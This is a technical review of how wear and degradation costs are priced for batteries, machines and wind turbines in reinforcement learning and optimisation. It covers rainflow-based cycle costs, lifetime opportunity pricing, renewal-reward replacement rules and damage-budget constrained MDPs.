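In *A Convex Cycle-based Degradation Model for Battery Energy Storage Planning and Operation*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters for frequency regulation, a service in which a grid operator sends batteries a rapidly changing signal to absorb or supply power. A battery's owner pays a penalty if the battery fails to follow the signal. The researchers optimized a 1-megawatt battery's response under three costs for wear, then scored each plan with full rainflow counting.

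| Annual result | No wear cost | Flat charge | Rainflow cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for the service ($1,000s) | 438 | 438 | 338.9 |
| Actual wear ($1,000s) | 300.1 | 300.1 | 162.9 |
| Profit after wear ($1,000s) | 137.9 | 137.9 | 176 |
| Battery life (months) | 6 | 6 | 11.1 |

The flat charge put the cost of wear at $207,200 a year, but the battery still followed the signal exactly, probably because the mismatch penalty was also a fixed price per unit of energy. When both prices are fixed, following the signal is worthwhile either for every unit or for none, and here it was worthwhile for every unit. Under a rainflow cost, the price per unit rises with cycle depth, so the battery can stop when further wear would cost more than the penalty. The rainflow plan was bound to do well because rainflow counting was also used to evaluate it, but its 28% gain in profit indicates how much profit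 the flat charge lost under that model.

When prices stay constant, the stopping point can be calculated without learning. In the pay-for-performance paper, Shi and colleagues find the depth at which the cost of the extra wear from going deeper equals the penalty for not following the signal. The battery follows the signal until the gap between its highest and lowest charge reaches that depth. They prove that the cost of this rule exceeds the best possible cost by at most a fixed amount, however long the battery runs. With a penalty of $150 per megawatt-hour, a battery price of $600 per kilowatt-hour and 5% losses each way, the limit is about 50% of capacity on the curve above. With the flatter curve in the convex-model study, 0.00045 · d^1.3, it is about 70%. The exponent of 1.3 implies that full-depth cycles do only twice as much damage per unit of energy as cycles of depth 0.1, although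 the same study cites a tenfold difference.

### Remembering three switching points

Electricity prices usually change through the day, and no simple rule then gives the right cycle depth, so reinforcement learning is a natural fit. Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, trained an agent to trade electricity and provide frequency regulation at the same time. To make the cost of wear depend on the current state, they added the charge levels at the last three turning points (which they call switching points) to what the agent observes.

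Their cost for a half-cycle of depth d is

Φ(d) = α · e^(βd), with α = 0.0045 and β = 1.3.

At each step, the agent pays the increase in this cost:

h_t = α · e^(β|c_t + b_t − c_t⁽²⁾|) − α · e^(β|c_t − c_t⁽²⁾|)

Here c_t is the current charge, b_t is the amount the agent adds or removes, and c_t⁽²⁾ is the charge at the latest switching point. When a small cycle closes inside a larger one, a set of rules discards the small cycle's switching points, and depth is again measured from the older switching point.

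Kwon and Zhu compared this with a linear cost, whose rate is the total cycle cost of the most recent run divided by the energy moved in that run. The rate is recalculated as training proceeds. They simulated a 200-kilowatt-hour battery using real prices from Texas and a real regulation signal from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action, on seven daily profiles, with up to 2,000 one-day episodes. They tested the policies on 60 other daily runs.

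The agent with the cycle-based cost earned a higher reward on 73% of the test days. When the researchers doubled α, it did so on 82%. Most of the gain came from less wear, with little change in electricity costs or regulation penalties. On one sample day, the linear agent made eight more large cycles than the cycle-based one.

The size of the gain is harder to establish. With the doubled α, the paper reports an average advantage of 176.5 over all 60 days, but 172.8 over the days when the cycle-based agent won. Including the losing days can't raise the average, so at least one figure is wrong. The separate averages for winning and losing days still imply clear gains of about 62 for the original α and 117 for the doubled one.

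Three switching points are not always enough either, although Kwon and Zhu state that they are. Suppose the charge goes from 0.1 to 0.9, then to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and finally climbs to 1. The cycle between 0.7 and 0.5 closes as the climb passes 0.7, and the cycle between 0.9 and 0.3 closes as it passes 0.9. The rest of the climb deepens the charge that began at 0.1. But by then the three-point memory has dropped both 0.1 and 0.9, so it keeps measuring from 0.3. On the power-law curve above, this makes the calculated cost of the last step, from 0.9 to 1, 24% too low. A fast regulation signal reverses often enough to make nested cycles like these likely, though the tests don't show how often they affected the agent's choices.

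### One deep cycle or several shallow ones

Kwon and Zhu also claim that the step costs add up exactly to the cycle cost. A single charge from 0 to 0.5 is enough to check this. The cycle cost is 0.0045 · e^0.65, or 0.0086. The step costs add up to

0.0045 · e^0.65 − 0.0045 · e^0 = 0.0041.

The missing 0.0045 is α. Their formula gives a half-cycle of zero depth a cost of α, but their proof starts each half-cycle from a cost of zero. The step costs therefore leave out α every time the battery changes direction. If the number of half-cycles were fixed, this would be a harmless constant. But the agent decides how often to reverse, so the omission changes its incentives:

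| Movement | Cycle cost | Sum of step costs |
|---|---|---|
| One half-cycle of depth 0.5 | 0.0086 | 0.0041 |
| Two half-cycles of depth 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0035 |

The single deep movement has the lower cycle cost, and Kwon and Zhu say that their model generally favors fewer, deeper cycles. But the agent actually incurred the step costs, and their total is lower for the two shallow movements. This is true at every depth because the step costs add up to α(e^(βd) − 1), a curve that starts at zero and gets steeper. Shi and colleagues prove in the convex-model paper that splitting a cycle never raises the total under such a curve.

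The agent's incentive matches the laboratory evidence better than the formula it was supposed to reproduce does. Under the cycle cost, a half-cycle of almost no depth costs 27% as much as a full-depth one, and ten cycles of depth 0.1 cost about three times as much as one full-depth cycle. The measurements that Shi and colleagues cite strongly support the opposite ranking. Kwon and Zhu cite the convex-model paper for their constants, but in that paper 1.3 is the exponent of a power law, which is zero at zero depth, and the multiplier is a tenth as large. The larger multiplier could reflect a different price, but the cost at zero depth comes from replacing the power law with an exponential.

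The test results can't show which preference the agent learned. Removing an unprofitable cycle saves money under both formulas, so the smoother operation on the sample day is consistent with either. The comparison with the linear cost is also confounded, because the linear rate as written includes α for every half-cycle and the step costs don't. The two agents' penalties therefore differed in average size as well as shape.

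The sums agree if the step-by-step method uses a curve with Φ(0) = 0, such as the power law. This is better than adding α back at each reversal, which would also make the sums agree but would push the agent toward deep cycles.

### A proxy with a separate score

*Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, by Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, appeared in January 2026 and uses nearly the same step cost for a different decision. Two batteries must together follow a regulation signal as far as they can, and the agent chooses how to divide the work. Its reward at each step is

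R_t = −Σᵢ [α · e^(β|bᵢ + aᵢ − sᵢ|) − α · e^(β|bᵢ − sᵢ|)]

where bᵢ is the charge of battery i, aᵢ is the amount added or removed, and sᵢ is the charge at its current switching point. The environment keeps a running list of switching points. When a small cycle closes, sᵢ can move back to an older point, however many cycles sit inside one another. This avoids the three-point limit in calculating the reward, but the agent observes only the current switching point of each battery and can't tell when the reference will jump back.

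Srinivasa and colleagues describe the reward as a proxy for true wear. After training, they calculate the damage separately by running rainflow counting over the complete record. They compare the trained agent with a split in proportion to capacity and with a greedy rule that picks the split with the lowest proxy cost at the current step.

In the tests on an artificial signal, the greedy rule had a better proxy score than the proportional split for all nine pairs of battery sizes, but it caused more actual damage for seven of them. The trained agent had the best proxy score for all nine pairs and caused the least damage for eight, but it caused the most damage for the remaining pair.

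Part of the mismatch may arise because the reward and the scoring use different damage curves. Under the proxy used in the reward, splitting a cycle into two shallower ones always saves money. But under the scoring curve, splitting a cycle in half reduces damage only if the cycle is deeper than about 44% of capacity, and increases damage if it is shallower. A policy could therefore improve its proxy score by making many small cycles while the measured damage rose.

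Results were steadier with a real PJM signal. The table shows the combined damage to both batteries, in thousandths of a battery's life, for four of the eleven size pairs.

| Battery capacities | Proportional split | Greedy rule | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 15 and 20 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 50 and 50 | 17.2 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| 100 and 100 | 15.1 | 8.7 | 6.8 |

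Across all eleven pairs, the trained agent did 21% to 55% less damage than the proportional split. But the greedy rule, which doesn't look ahead, achieved most of that reduction. Compared with the greedy rule, the agent did the same damage for four pairs, slightly more for one, and 1% to 22% less for the other six, with the largest gains on the largest batteries. Much of the benefit thus came from having a penalty that rises with depth, and long-range planning helped mainly when the batteries had spare capacity.

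The proxy score barely reflected some of these gains. For the largest pair, the trained agent's damage was 22% below the greedy rule's, but its proxy score was only 0.3% better. Selecting policies by proxy score alone could easily miss such an improvement, so the separate rainflow score is worth computing. The real-signal test is limited because the researchers trained and evaluated the agent on the same 13 days of data.

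### Cycles that cross midnight

If the controller plans a whole day at once, rainflow counting can run on the complete plan, so damage doesn't have to be assigned to individual steps. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues train a neural network this way for home batteries with solar panels. The network takes a day's forecasts and produces 96 quarter-hour decisions. Because the battery model and the damage formula are both explicit, training can calculate how a change in the network would alter the day's total cost, without trial and error. But rainflow damage responds only to changes at the peaks and valleys, so the network gets little guidance about the hours between them. The researchers add an approximate signal for those hours and keep the exact damage in the cost.

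They evaluated the method on 3,650 battery-days. A network trained on all ten batteries came within 3.33% of conventional optimization and took 62 seconds, compared with 9.7 hours for the conventional method. The approach depends on usable forecasts, so it suits daily solar output and electricity prices better than a regulation signal, which Kwon and Zhu describe as close to unpredictable.

Planning one day at a time brings back a version of the reset problem. In this set-up, the battery starts and ends each day at half charge, and the rainflow count restarts daily. Suppose the battery falls to 0.1 one evening, returns to 0.5 by midnight and climbs to 0.9 the next morning. A continuous count would record one charge of depth 0.8, but the daily counts record two of depth 0.4, which together cause less than half as much damage on the paper's curve. Carrying the open turning points over to the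 next day would remove this error. Doing the same would also help any step-by-step method that clears its switching points when an episode ends.

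## Setting the price of damage at the end of an episode

To subtract wear from a reward, an engineer needs a damage model and a price for the damage. This price is the future reward that the owner loses by using up one more unit of the machine's life. It depends on what the machine could still earn, so the price of the same wear can be zero in one factory and high in another.

### From the value of a machine to a charge per step

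Let V(h) be the most that a machine with damage h can earn from now on. Suppose an episode earns R and leaves the damage at h′. The Bellman equation, the standard recursion for such values, splits the machine's lifetime earnings into this episode's earnings and everything that comes afterwards:

V(h) = max E[R + V(h′)]

The maximum is over all ways of running the episode, and E is the average over chance events. An owner who discounts future money multiplies V(h′) by a factor slightly below 1.

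An agent that maximizes R alone ignores the second term. If the engineer adds V(h′) to the return at the end of the episode, the agent's objective becomes the right-hand side of the equation, and the best policy for the episode is also the best for the machine's whole life. This works even if the next episode starts with a new machine, because the return already includes the value of the old one. Adding V(h′) is a form of bootstrapping at a time limit, with an end value the engineer calculates beforehand.

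One episode normally uses a tiny part of a life, so V is almost a straight line between h and h′:

V(h′) ≈ V(h) − λ(h′ − h), where λ = −dV/dh

The slope λ is the price of damage. Nothing the agent does during the episode changes V(h), so the engineer can drop it from the objective without affecting the agent's choices. This leaves R minus λ times the damage. Since damage adds up over the steps, the engineer can subtract λ times each step's damage from that step's reward. If one episode can use up much of the remaining life, the straight-line approximation is no longer accurate, and the engineer has to use the full difference between V(h) and V(h′).

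For most training algorithms, a charge at each step is safer than a single value at the end. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps in an episode, a value that arrives on the last step adds almost nothing to the return from the first. It is also hard to estimate the end value precisely enough to tell a hard episode from a gentle one. Suppose a new machine's life is worth 200,000, and one hard episode lowers that value by 300 more than one gentle episode does. The difference is 0.15% of the total, and a neural network's estimate of V could easily be wrong by more.

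### One machine, four prices

At a price of λ for a whole life, a gentle episode on the factory machine is worth 100 − λ/2000 and a hard one is worth 110 − λ/500. Hard use is better only when λ is below about 6,667. The right λ depends on the owner's plans:

| Owner's situation | Price of a whole life | Gentle episode after charge | Hard episode after charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a new machine whenever one wears out | 20,000 | 90 | 70 |
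| Has one machine, no replacement, unlimited time | 200,000 | 0 | −290 |
| Has a new machine and 400 episodes left, then scraps it | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Has a new machine and 400 episodes left, then sells it for 10,000 times the share of life left | 10,000 | 95 | 90 |

An owner who keeps replacing the machine buys a new one each time the old one wears out, so each machine life used up costs 20,000. Charging for the damage turns the episode returns into the long-run averages of 90 and 70.

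If no replacement exists, the machine's life is worth everything it could earn with gentle use, which is 200,000. A gentle episode then has a net value of exactly zero. This is correct because an owner with unlimited time loses nothing by leaving the machine idle for a day and using it later.

A new machine run hard for the last 400 episodes uses up only 80% of its life. If the owner will then scrap it, the unused life is worth nothing, so hard use is the right choice. A half-worn machine would fail after 250 hard episodes, so its remaining life would still have value. With 600 episodes left, even a new machine does best with a mixture of hard and gentle use. The answer changes again if the owner can sell the machine at the end.

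Interest makes the price of damage change as the machine ages. Suppose the owner who keeps buying machines runs one gentle episode a day and discounts future money at 5% a year. When a machine is new, the next purchase is about five and a half years away, so bringing it forward by a day costs relatively little. The price of a whole machine life starts at about 17,400 and rises to about 22,800 as the purchase approaches. An agent trained with a changing price has to observe the machine's health, and also the time left if there is a deadline. Otherwise it can only learn a policy that compromises between the prices.

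### Purchase cost and lost earnings

The usual method in the battery industry is amortization, which spreads the purchase cost over the battery's rated life. If an owner pays $1,000 for a battery and retires it after it has lost 20% of its capacity, each percentage point of lost capacity costs $50. The method is popular because the owner knows the purchase price. Xu cites a case in which an amortized charge tripled a battery's lifetime revenue compared with ignoring wear, but the battery still earned only about $200 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, less than the $300 it had cost.

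The alternative is to charge the opportunity cost, meaning the future earnings the owner gives up. To test how much the difference matters, Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, simulated a battery that bought and sold electricity until its capacity fell to 80% of the original. The optimizer had an exact copy of the simulated battery's aging model, so only the price of damage could be wrong. The researchers multiplied the amortized charge by a range of weights.

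The best weight was about 6 with no interest and about 3 at 5% interest. Profit can reportedly fall 30% to 50% below the best when the charge doesn't match the lost revenue. With no interest, the best-run battery earned about six times its purchase cost, so the best price for a battery's life was roughly what the battery could earn over that life. The factory machine without a replacement follows the same rule, with a price ten times its purchase cost.

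Amortization can also set the price too high. *Power System Dispatch with Marginal Degradation Cost of Battery Storage* (He, Kar and colleagues, 2019) simulated a small grid with a wind farm, a thermal power plant and a 200-megawatt-hour battery. The best price of wear rose from about $7 per megawatt-hour moved in the first year to $13 in the fifteenth, while the amortized price was $17 throughout. With the best prices, the battery saved the grid $9.4 million over its life, compared with $4.1 million under amortization. At the higher price, the battery was used only when it was very profitable, but it still aged while idle.

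He and colleagues argue that the purchase cost should not affect daily operation because the owner has already paid it. That is right for the battery now in use, but heavier use also brings forward the purchase of the next one. Both simulations count only one battery's benefits and ignore its replacement, which is why basing the damage charge on the purchase price gives such poor results in them. For an operator who will replace each battery as it wears out, at a known cost, something close to the amortized charge can be correct.

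### Searching for a lifetime price

He and several co-authors had already worked out a practical way to find the opportunity cost, which they call an intertemporal framework. He, Ciez and colleagues (2018), in *The Economic End of Life of Electrochemical Energy Storage*, describe it as a search over a single number, the lifetime price of wear:

1. Pick a trial price.
2. Simulate every day of the battery's life, using the battery each day only up to the point where the extra revenue per unit of damage equals the price.
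3. Add up the discounted revenue until the battery wears out.
4. Repeat with other trial prices and keep the one that gives the highest total.

Within each simulated life, the daily price of damage rises at the owner's interest rate, 7% a year in the study. Early revenue is worth more, so the battery is used more heavily early in its life.

The dispatch paper proves that a series of daily prices can make separate daily decisions reproduce the best lifetime plan, provided that using the battery more brings diminishing returns within each day. One part of each price reflects the shortening of the battery's life, and the second reflects the capacity and efficiency the battery loses while still in service. In the small grid, leaving out the second part reduced the savings by only 3%, to $9.1 million.

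The 2018 paper also found that a battery's remaining life can lose its value before the battery wears out. With California electricity prices from 2016, a battery with fixed costs of $9 per kilowatt per year stayed profitable until it wore out in its eighth year. With fixed costs of $16, it stopped covering them after its fifth year. Beyond that point V is zero although the battery still works, so an agent that saved battery life for those later years would give up revenue without gaining anything in return.

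### Working backward from the last day

A lifetime price adjusted only for interest can't reflect how worn a particular battery is. Xu calculates a separate price for each date and level of health. The calculation starts on the last day of a project, when the battery is worth nothing to its owner or only its resale price. For health levels one percentage point apart, a program finds the best way to run the battery that day. The results give the battery's value at the start of the day, and the program uses them to solve the day before:

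V_n(E) = max [O_n + γV_{n+1}(E − loss)]

Here E is the battery's capacity, O_n is the revenue on day n, and the loss covers both use and age. The daily discount γ reflects the owner's interest rate and is unrelated to the discount factor of a training algorithm.

Xu gives a simplified example. A battery has 90% of its original capacity, and a day's trading would earn $200 but reduce the capacity to 89.5%. Based on the results for later days, a battery at 90% can earn another $10,000 and one at 89.5% another $9,900. The wear costs $100 in future earnings, which is less than the $200 from trading, so the operator should trade. The battery's value at the start of the day is then $200 + $9,900, or $10,100.

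The example also shows why the price must be the slope of V rather than an average. If the battery's life ends at 80%, its remaining 20 half-points are worth $500 each on average. An operator who charged $500 per half-point would turn down the $200, although the next half-point is worth only $100.

A second version of the algorithm takes the slope at each health level as the price of damage for whatever control rule the operator uses. The program simulates the rule and updates the values from the results, so the rule could be a trained agent. Xu measures each slope toward the next lower health level because lost capacity never comes back.

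Xu applied the method to a one-megawatt-hour battery trading over ten years of real New York prices. The computation took about an hour on a personal computer. Near the end of the battery's life, a full cycle cost up to ten times as much in lost earnings as it did when the battery was new. This is probably because a new battery has more life than it can use profitably before the deadline, while each cycle of an old battery leaves one fewer for later.

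This pattern makes used batteries surprisingly valuable. Batteries that started at 80% of their original capacity could deliver on average only 42% as much energy over their lives as new ones, but they were worth about 60% as much with ten years of the project left and about 95% as much near its end. In a second case study, on frequency regulation, a control strategy that took wear into account raised the value of used batteries by about half but had little effect on the value of new ones. The New York values are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the operator knows all future electricity prices.

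Working backward hour by hour takes too much computation when the battery model includes detailed chemistry. Holtorf and Shin (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, step backward through health instead of time, which is possible because a battery always loses some capacity, even when idle. Their grid has 100 health levels, compared with about 12,000 hourly decisions over the battery's life. At each level, the program calculates the battery's value and the slope of that value. In operation, the controller plans only one hour ahead and adds the stored value of the health and charge that will remain.

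Holtorf and Shin built the value function from French market data for 2021 and tested it on data from 2022 onward. The controller using it earned over 25% more than one with a constant price of damage, and over 10% more than one that also had to return to half charge every hour. They had tried a wide range of constant prices for both of those controllers. The gains don't all come from varying the price of damage, though, because the new controller also put a value on stored charge. The first constant-price controller didn't include that value, and the second couldn't use it because its charge at the end of each hour was fixed.

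Holtorf and Shin avoided reinforcement learning because an agent would need extremely long simulated runs to connect an hour's trading with its effects years later. But an engineer could calculate a price this way and put it in an agent's reward, and the agent could then train on short episodes.

Using real market data from Great Britain, Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026) found in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage* that accounting for aging raised a battery's lifetime revenue by up to 32%. More accurate aging models added up to 16% over simpler ones. High interest rates made it more profitable to use the battery aggressively, and the most profitable mix of services changed as the battery aged.

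### Estimating the price during operation

Operators don't know future electricity prices, but they can estimate the price of damage from recent results. Kumtepeli and colleagues divided the revenue from each planning step by the damage it caused, and set the price to the average of these ratios over the past year. In their simulation, which used a single year of electricity prices, this method's profit was within 0.03% of the profit from the best fixed price.

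Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, show that the same average can set the price far too low. In their example, each day offers a random revenue between 0 and 1 per unit of damage, and the battery loses 0.01 units a day even when idle. The best price is about 0.87, so the battery should work only on roughly the best eighth of days. On an idle day the ratio of revenue to damage is zero, and these zeros pull the average down to about 0.41. At that price the battery also works on mediocre days and wears out early. It earned 140 in total, compared with a best possible total of 174.

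Dividing total revenue by total damage avoids the problem, because idle days add very little to either total. Umenberger and Rasmussen's algorithm uses this ratio as its starting price, then raises the price when damage exceeds the planned daily rate and lowers it when damage is below that rate. The algorithm earned 171 in the example.

If each day's opportunities come at random from a fixed distribution, the average daily shortfall from the best possible result shrinks toward zero as the project gets longer. If conditions can change in the worst possible way, the guarantee is much weaker, and with the example's numbers it would be only about one eleventh of the best result. A second algorithm also uses an outside forecast of the price of damage. The operator chooses how much revenue to risk by departing from the forecast, and the algorithm uses its own estimate as far as that limit allows.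 Umenberger and Rasmussen have not yet tested either algorithm on real electricity prices.

### Parts that the owner keeps replacing

For a part that the owner replaces again and again, renewal-reward theory gives a shortcut. It treats the time from one replacement to the next as a cycle. If the cycles are statistically alike and each new part is as good as the last, then

long-run average per episode = expected earnings per cycle / expected episodes per cycle.

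For the factory machine, the formula again gives averages of 90 and 70. A gentle episode earns 100 but the long-run average is 90, so the price of the 1/2000 of a life that the episode uses up must be 10, and the price of a whole life must be 20,000.

Here too, averaging separate ratios gives the wrong answer. If two parts cost 10 each and last 100 and 300 days, the cost is 20/400, or 0.05 a day, but the average of their separate daily costs is 0.067.

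Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, use the long-run rate to decide when to replace a part that is expensive to lose. Let c be the long-run maintenance cost per unit of time. Keeping the old part for another interval Δt postpones the whole series of future replacements and saves cΔt, but the part may fail first. Their rule is to replace it now if

cΔt < p[C_f − C_p + c(Δt − m)]

where p is the probability of failure within the interval, C_f is the cost of replacement after a failure, C_p is the cost of a planned replacement, and m is the average time to failure among parts that fail within the interval.

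Suppose a planned replacement costs 10, a failure costs 100, parts last 225 flights on average, and the airline can replace them every 10 flights. A rough estimate of c is 10/225, so under the rule the airline should replace a part once its probability of failure passes about 0.5%. The threshold is this low because the airline will have to buy a new part eventually, and replacing the old one now gives up only ten flights of its life. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 10% because it compares the full cost of a planned replacement with the expected cost of a failure.

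In simulations with the same average life, Koutas and Straub's rule cost much less than the rule of thumb. When they tuned both on a million simulated lifetimes, the two performed equally well. Tuning on only ten lifetimes could make a policy worse than its default setting. They also used records of 100 simulated aircraft engines to test a version that decides when to order spare parts. The untuned rule was the best or close to it at every cost ratio.

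The replacement rule compares replacing a part now only with replacing it at the next opportunity, so it tends to replace parts slightly early. It also takes the operator's use of the part as given, so an agent that controls how hard the part works still needs a penalty for damage.

### Wrong wear rates and changing markets

The charge in the reward is the price multiplied by the modeled damage, so an error in either one changes the reward the agent learns from. In the factory machine example, the agent still learns gentle use despite fairly large errors. At the correct price of 20,000, it does so unless the model predicts that the machine will last more than 1,000 episodes of hard use, when it actually lasts 500. With the correct wear rates, it does so unless the price is less than a third of the correct one. Past either limit, the agent learns hard use, and the owner loses 20 per episode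 on average.

A real wear model with one fixed rate can be wrong by more than that, given the twelvefold spread in the Sandia battery tests. Leaving out a source of wear is worse than random error, because a learning agent can reduce its penalty by shifting wear to where the model doesn't count it. For example, a battery agent penalized only for cycle depth has no reason to keep the cells cool.

The correct price also changes with the market. In He and colleagues' small grid, it rose linearly with the running cost of the thermal power plant, whose output the battery replaces. Holtorf and Shin cite reports that annual revenue from two-hour batteries has fallen by nearly 50% in Texas, California and the UK. An operator who kept the old price after such a fall would price damage at about twice the earnings at stake, and the battery would sit idle too often while still aging. A one-year average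 of past revenue would correct the price only gradually.

The best price for battery wear can also depend on how the battery is used. *Battery Valuation and Management for Battery Swapping Station with an Intertemporal Framework* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) modeled a station that trades electricity and can also swap charged batteries into electric vehicles. With the same batteries and aging model, the best price was $35 per megawatt-hour with swapping and $30 without it.

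He and colleagues recommend repeating the long-term calculation only after significant unforeseen changes to the grid. A trained agent normally has to be retrained when the price changes. An engineer can avoid some retraining by varying the price during training and including it in the agent's observations, so that the agent learns how to act at each price.

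## Limiting damage with a budget

An owner may know how long a machine has to last without knowing what its wear is worth. A wind turbine may have to stand for 25 years, or a pump may have to run until the factory closes. The engineer can then give the agent a damage budget and leave the price of damage open. The problem becomes

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T] ≤ B,

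where r_t is the reward at step t, d_t is the damage, and B is the budget for all T steps. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. It still needs a wear model to supply d_t, and someone has to choose B.

### A machine that has to last 600 episodes

Suppose the factory will close after 600 episodes and the owner can't replace the machine before then. The machine is new, so B is 1.

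| Plan | Damage | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle throughout | 0.30 | 60,000 |
| Hard until the machine fails | 1.00 | 55,000 |
| 466 hard episodes and 134 gentle ones | 0.999 | 64,660 |

Switching one episode from gentle to hard use earns an extra 10 and uses an extra 3/2000 of a life. Gentle use throughout leaves 0.7 of a life unused, enough for 466 switches. Each switch breaks even at the same price as before, about 6,667 for a whole life. This price is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which earnings would rise with a slightly larger budget.

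Charging the agent this price doesn't produce the best plan. At 6,667, both modes are worth 96.67 per episode after the charge, so the agent has no reason to prefer the best plan to hard use throughout, which would need 1.2 machines. The agent always chooses hard use if the price is slightly lower, and if it is slightly higher, the agent always chooses gentle use and leaves 70% of the machine's life unused.

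Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the difficulty isn't limited to machines. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the space between them. No fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent learns to meet both requirements. In battery trading, the problem largely disappears when each extra unit of damage in a day earns less than the one before, because each price then corresponds to one level of use.

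### A price that follows spending

The usual way to find the multiplier combines a fast loop and a slow one:

1. Choose a starting price λ, often zero.
2. In the fast loop, the agent learns to maximize r_t − λd_t, as if the price were permanent.
3. In the slow loop, a program measures the damage over a stretch of operation and subtracts that stretch's share of the budget. It multiplies the difference by a step size η and adds the result to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero.
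4. The fast loop resumes at the new price.

Overspending therefore raises the price, and underspending lowers it. For the machine, each episode's share of the budget is 1/600. With η = 300,000, a hard episode raises the price by 100 and a gentle one lowers it by 350. Suppose the agent has already learned the best mode at every price. Starting from a price of zero, it runs the machine hard for 67 episodes, until the price passes 6,667. After that, three or four hard episodes follow each gentle one, with an average of 3.5, the same ratio as in the best plan.

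The agent gets the mix right only because the penalty weight keeps changing. If the engineer fixed the weight at its latest value, the agent would stay in one mode permanently. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train the policy with the weight as an input and keep updating the weight after deployment. They prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, the long-run averages then meet every requirement, and the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η.

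But a long-run average can hide excess damage at the start. While the price climbs from zero, the agent runs the machine hard every time. Over 600 episodes the plan would use 1.02 lives, so the machine would fail about 13 episodes early. The excess equals the rise in the price divided by the step size η, so a larger η or a starting price near 6,667 would remove most of it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' procedure starts the price at zero, which is harmless when the limit applies to an average over unlimited time but matters for a machine with one life.

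In practice the agent also has to learn while the multiplier changes. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, point out that every change in the multiplier changes the reward, and therefore the values the agent is trying to estimate. This variation weakens the guarantees that theorists can prove for such methods.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

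The alternative is to let the agent observe how much of the budget is left. The environment starts a counter z at B and subtracts the damage at each step:

z_{t+1} = z_t − d_t

If the agent also observes the number of episodes left, n, a fixed policy solves the machine problem. It runs the machine hard whenever z − 1/500 is at least (n − 1)/2000, so that the budget left after a hard episode would still cover gentle use in all later episodes. This gives 466 hard episodes followed by 134 gentle ones.

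*Saute RL* (2022) uses this approach for safety limits. The agent receives its normal reward while some budget remains and a prohibitive penalty once the budget runs out. Because the budget is just the counter's starting value, one trained policy can work with several budgets. The method allows the safety cost to have its own discount factor γ_l, in which case the update becomes

z_{t+1} = (z_t − d_t)/γ_l.

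With γ_l = 0.99, unspent budget grows by about 1% at every step. A machine doesn't regain lost life, so γ_l should be 1 for lasting damage. Yu and colleagues make the related point that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average cost.

The counter can also track events. *Timing is Everything* (2022) gives the agent a fixed number of interventions and includes the remaining number in the state. An engineer could limit a motor's cold starts in the same way.

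A counter gives tighter control over individual machines than a multiplier does. The constraint at the start of this section limits expected damage, so a fleet would satisfy it even if the plan were to use 0.5 of a life on half the machines and 1.5 on the other half, which would then fail early. According to *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), penalties based on expected cost also make it hard for the agent to learn which actions caused a violation, because the expectation averages over all runs. Its method records each run's accumulated cost in the state and penalizes that run's violations. The size of the penalty and the point at which it begins may still need tuning for each environment.

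Yu and colleagues replace the sudden penalty with a gradual one. Their counter records how far the agent has overspent, and the agent's reward at each step is

r_t + Φ(z_t) − Φ(z_{t+1}),

where z is now the overspending so far. The function Φ is zero while the agent is within budget, curves upward as overspending begins, and then becomes a straight line. The price of a further unit of damage thus rises from zero to a fixed maximum as the overspending grows. Over a whole run the Φ terms cancel except for the last, so the total is the ordinary reward minus Φ of the final overspending.

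For problems small enough to list every state in a table, they prove that the reward lost during learning and the total overspending both grow roughly in proportion to √T, the best possible rate. Average overspending shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, but the total can keep growing. The guarantee therefore suits a limit on average emissions or delays better than a limit on the wear of a single part.

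Like the health state, the counter has to carry over between episodes, or training episodes have to start with many combinations of remaining budget and remaining time.

### Lifetime budgets for wind turbines

Damage budgets suit wind turbines because producing the same energy causes more wear in some winds than in others. A turbine in the wake of another receives slower, more turbulent air, so it produces less power while its blades and tower take heavier loads.

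Engineers often summarize these loads as a damage-equivalent load, the constant size of load cycle that would do the same damage as the irregular loads a part actually experienced:

DEL = (Σ nᵢLᵢ^m / N_eq)^(1/m)

Here nᵢ is the number of cycles of size Lᵢ, usually found by rainflow counting, and N_eq is a chosen reference number of cycles. The exponent m is the one in Basquin's law, so damage rises with the m-th power of the equivalent load. *From wind conditions to operational strategy* (Requate, Meyer and Hofmann, 2023) uses m = 3 for a steel tower and m = 10 for fiberglass blades.

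A conventional optimizer, with no learning agent, planned the whole life of a simulated 7.5-megawatt turbine in the middle of a nine-turbine farm. For each combination of wind speed and turbulence, it chose how far to reduce the turbine's power so as to maximize energy production while keeping damage over the normal 25-year lifetime within a limit.

With tower damage limited to 77% of normal, the turbine could run for almost 32 years and produce up to 17% more energy in total. It reduced wear by running at lower power in wakes and in light winds. But it produced roughly a tenth less energy each year, and at a 6% cost of capital the plan was worth €1.7 million less than normal operation. The most profitable plan limited damage to 90% of normal, ran the turbine for 27 years, and was worth about €0.5 million more than normal operation. The owner therefore still has to value future earnings to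 decide how large the budget should be.

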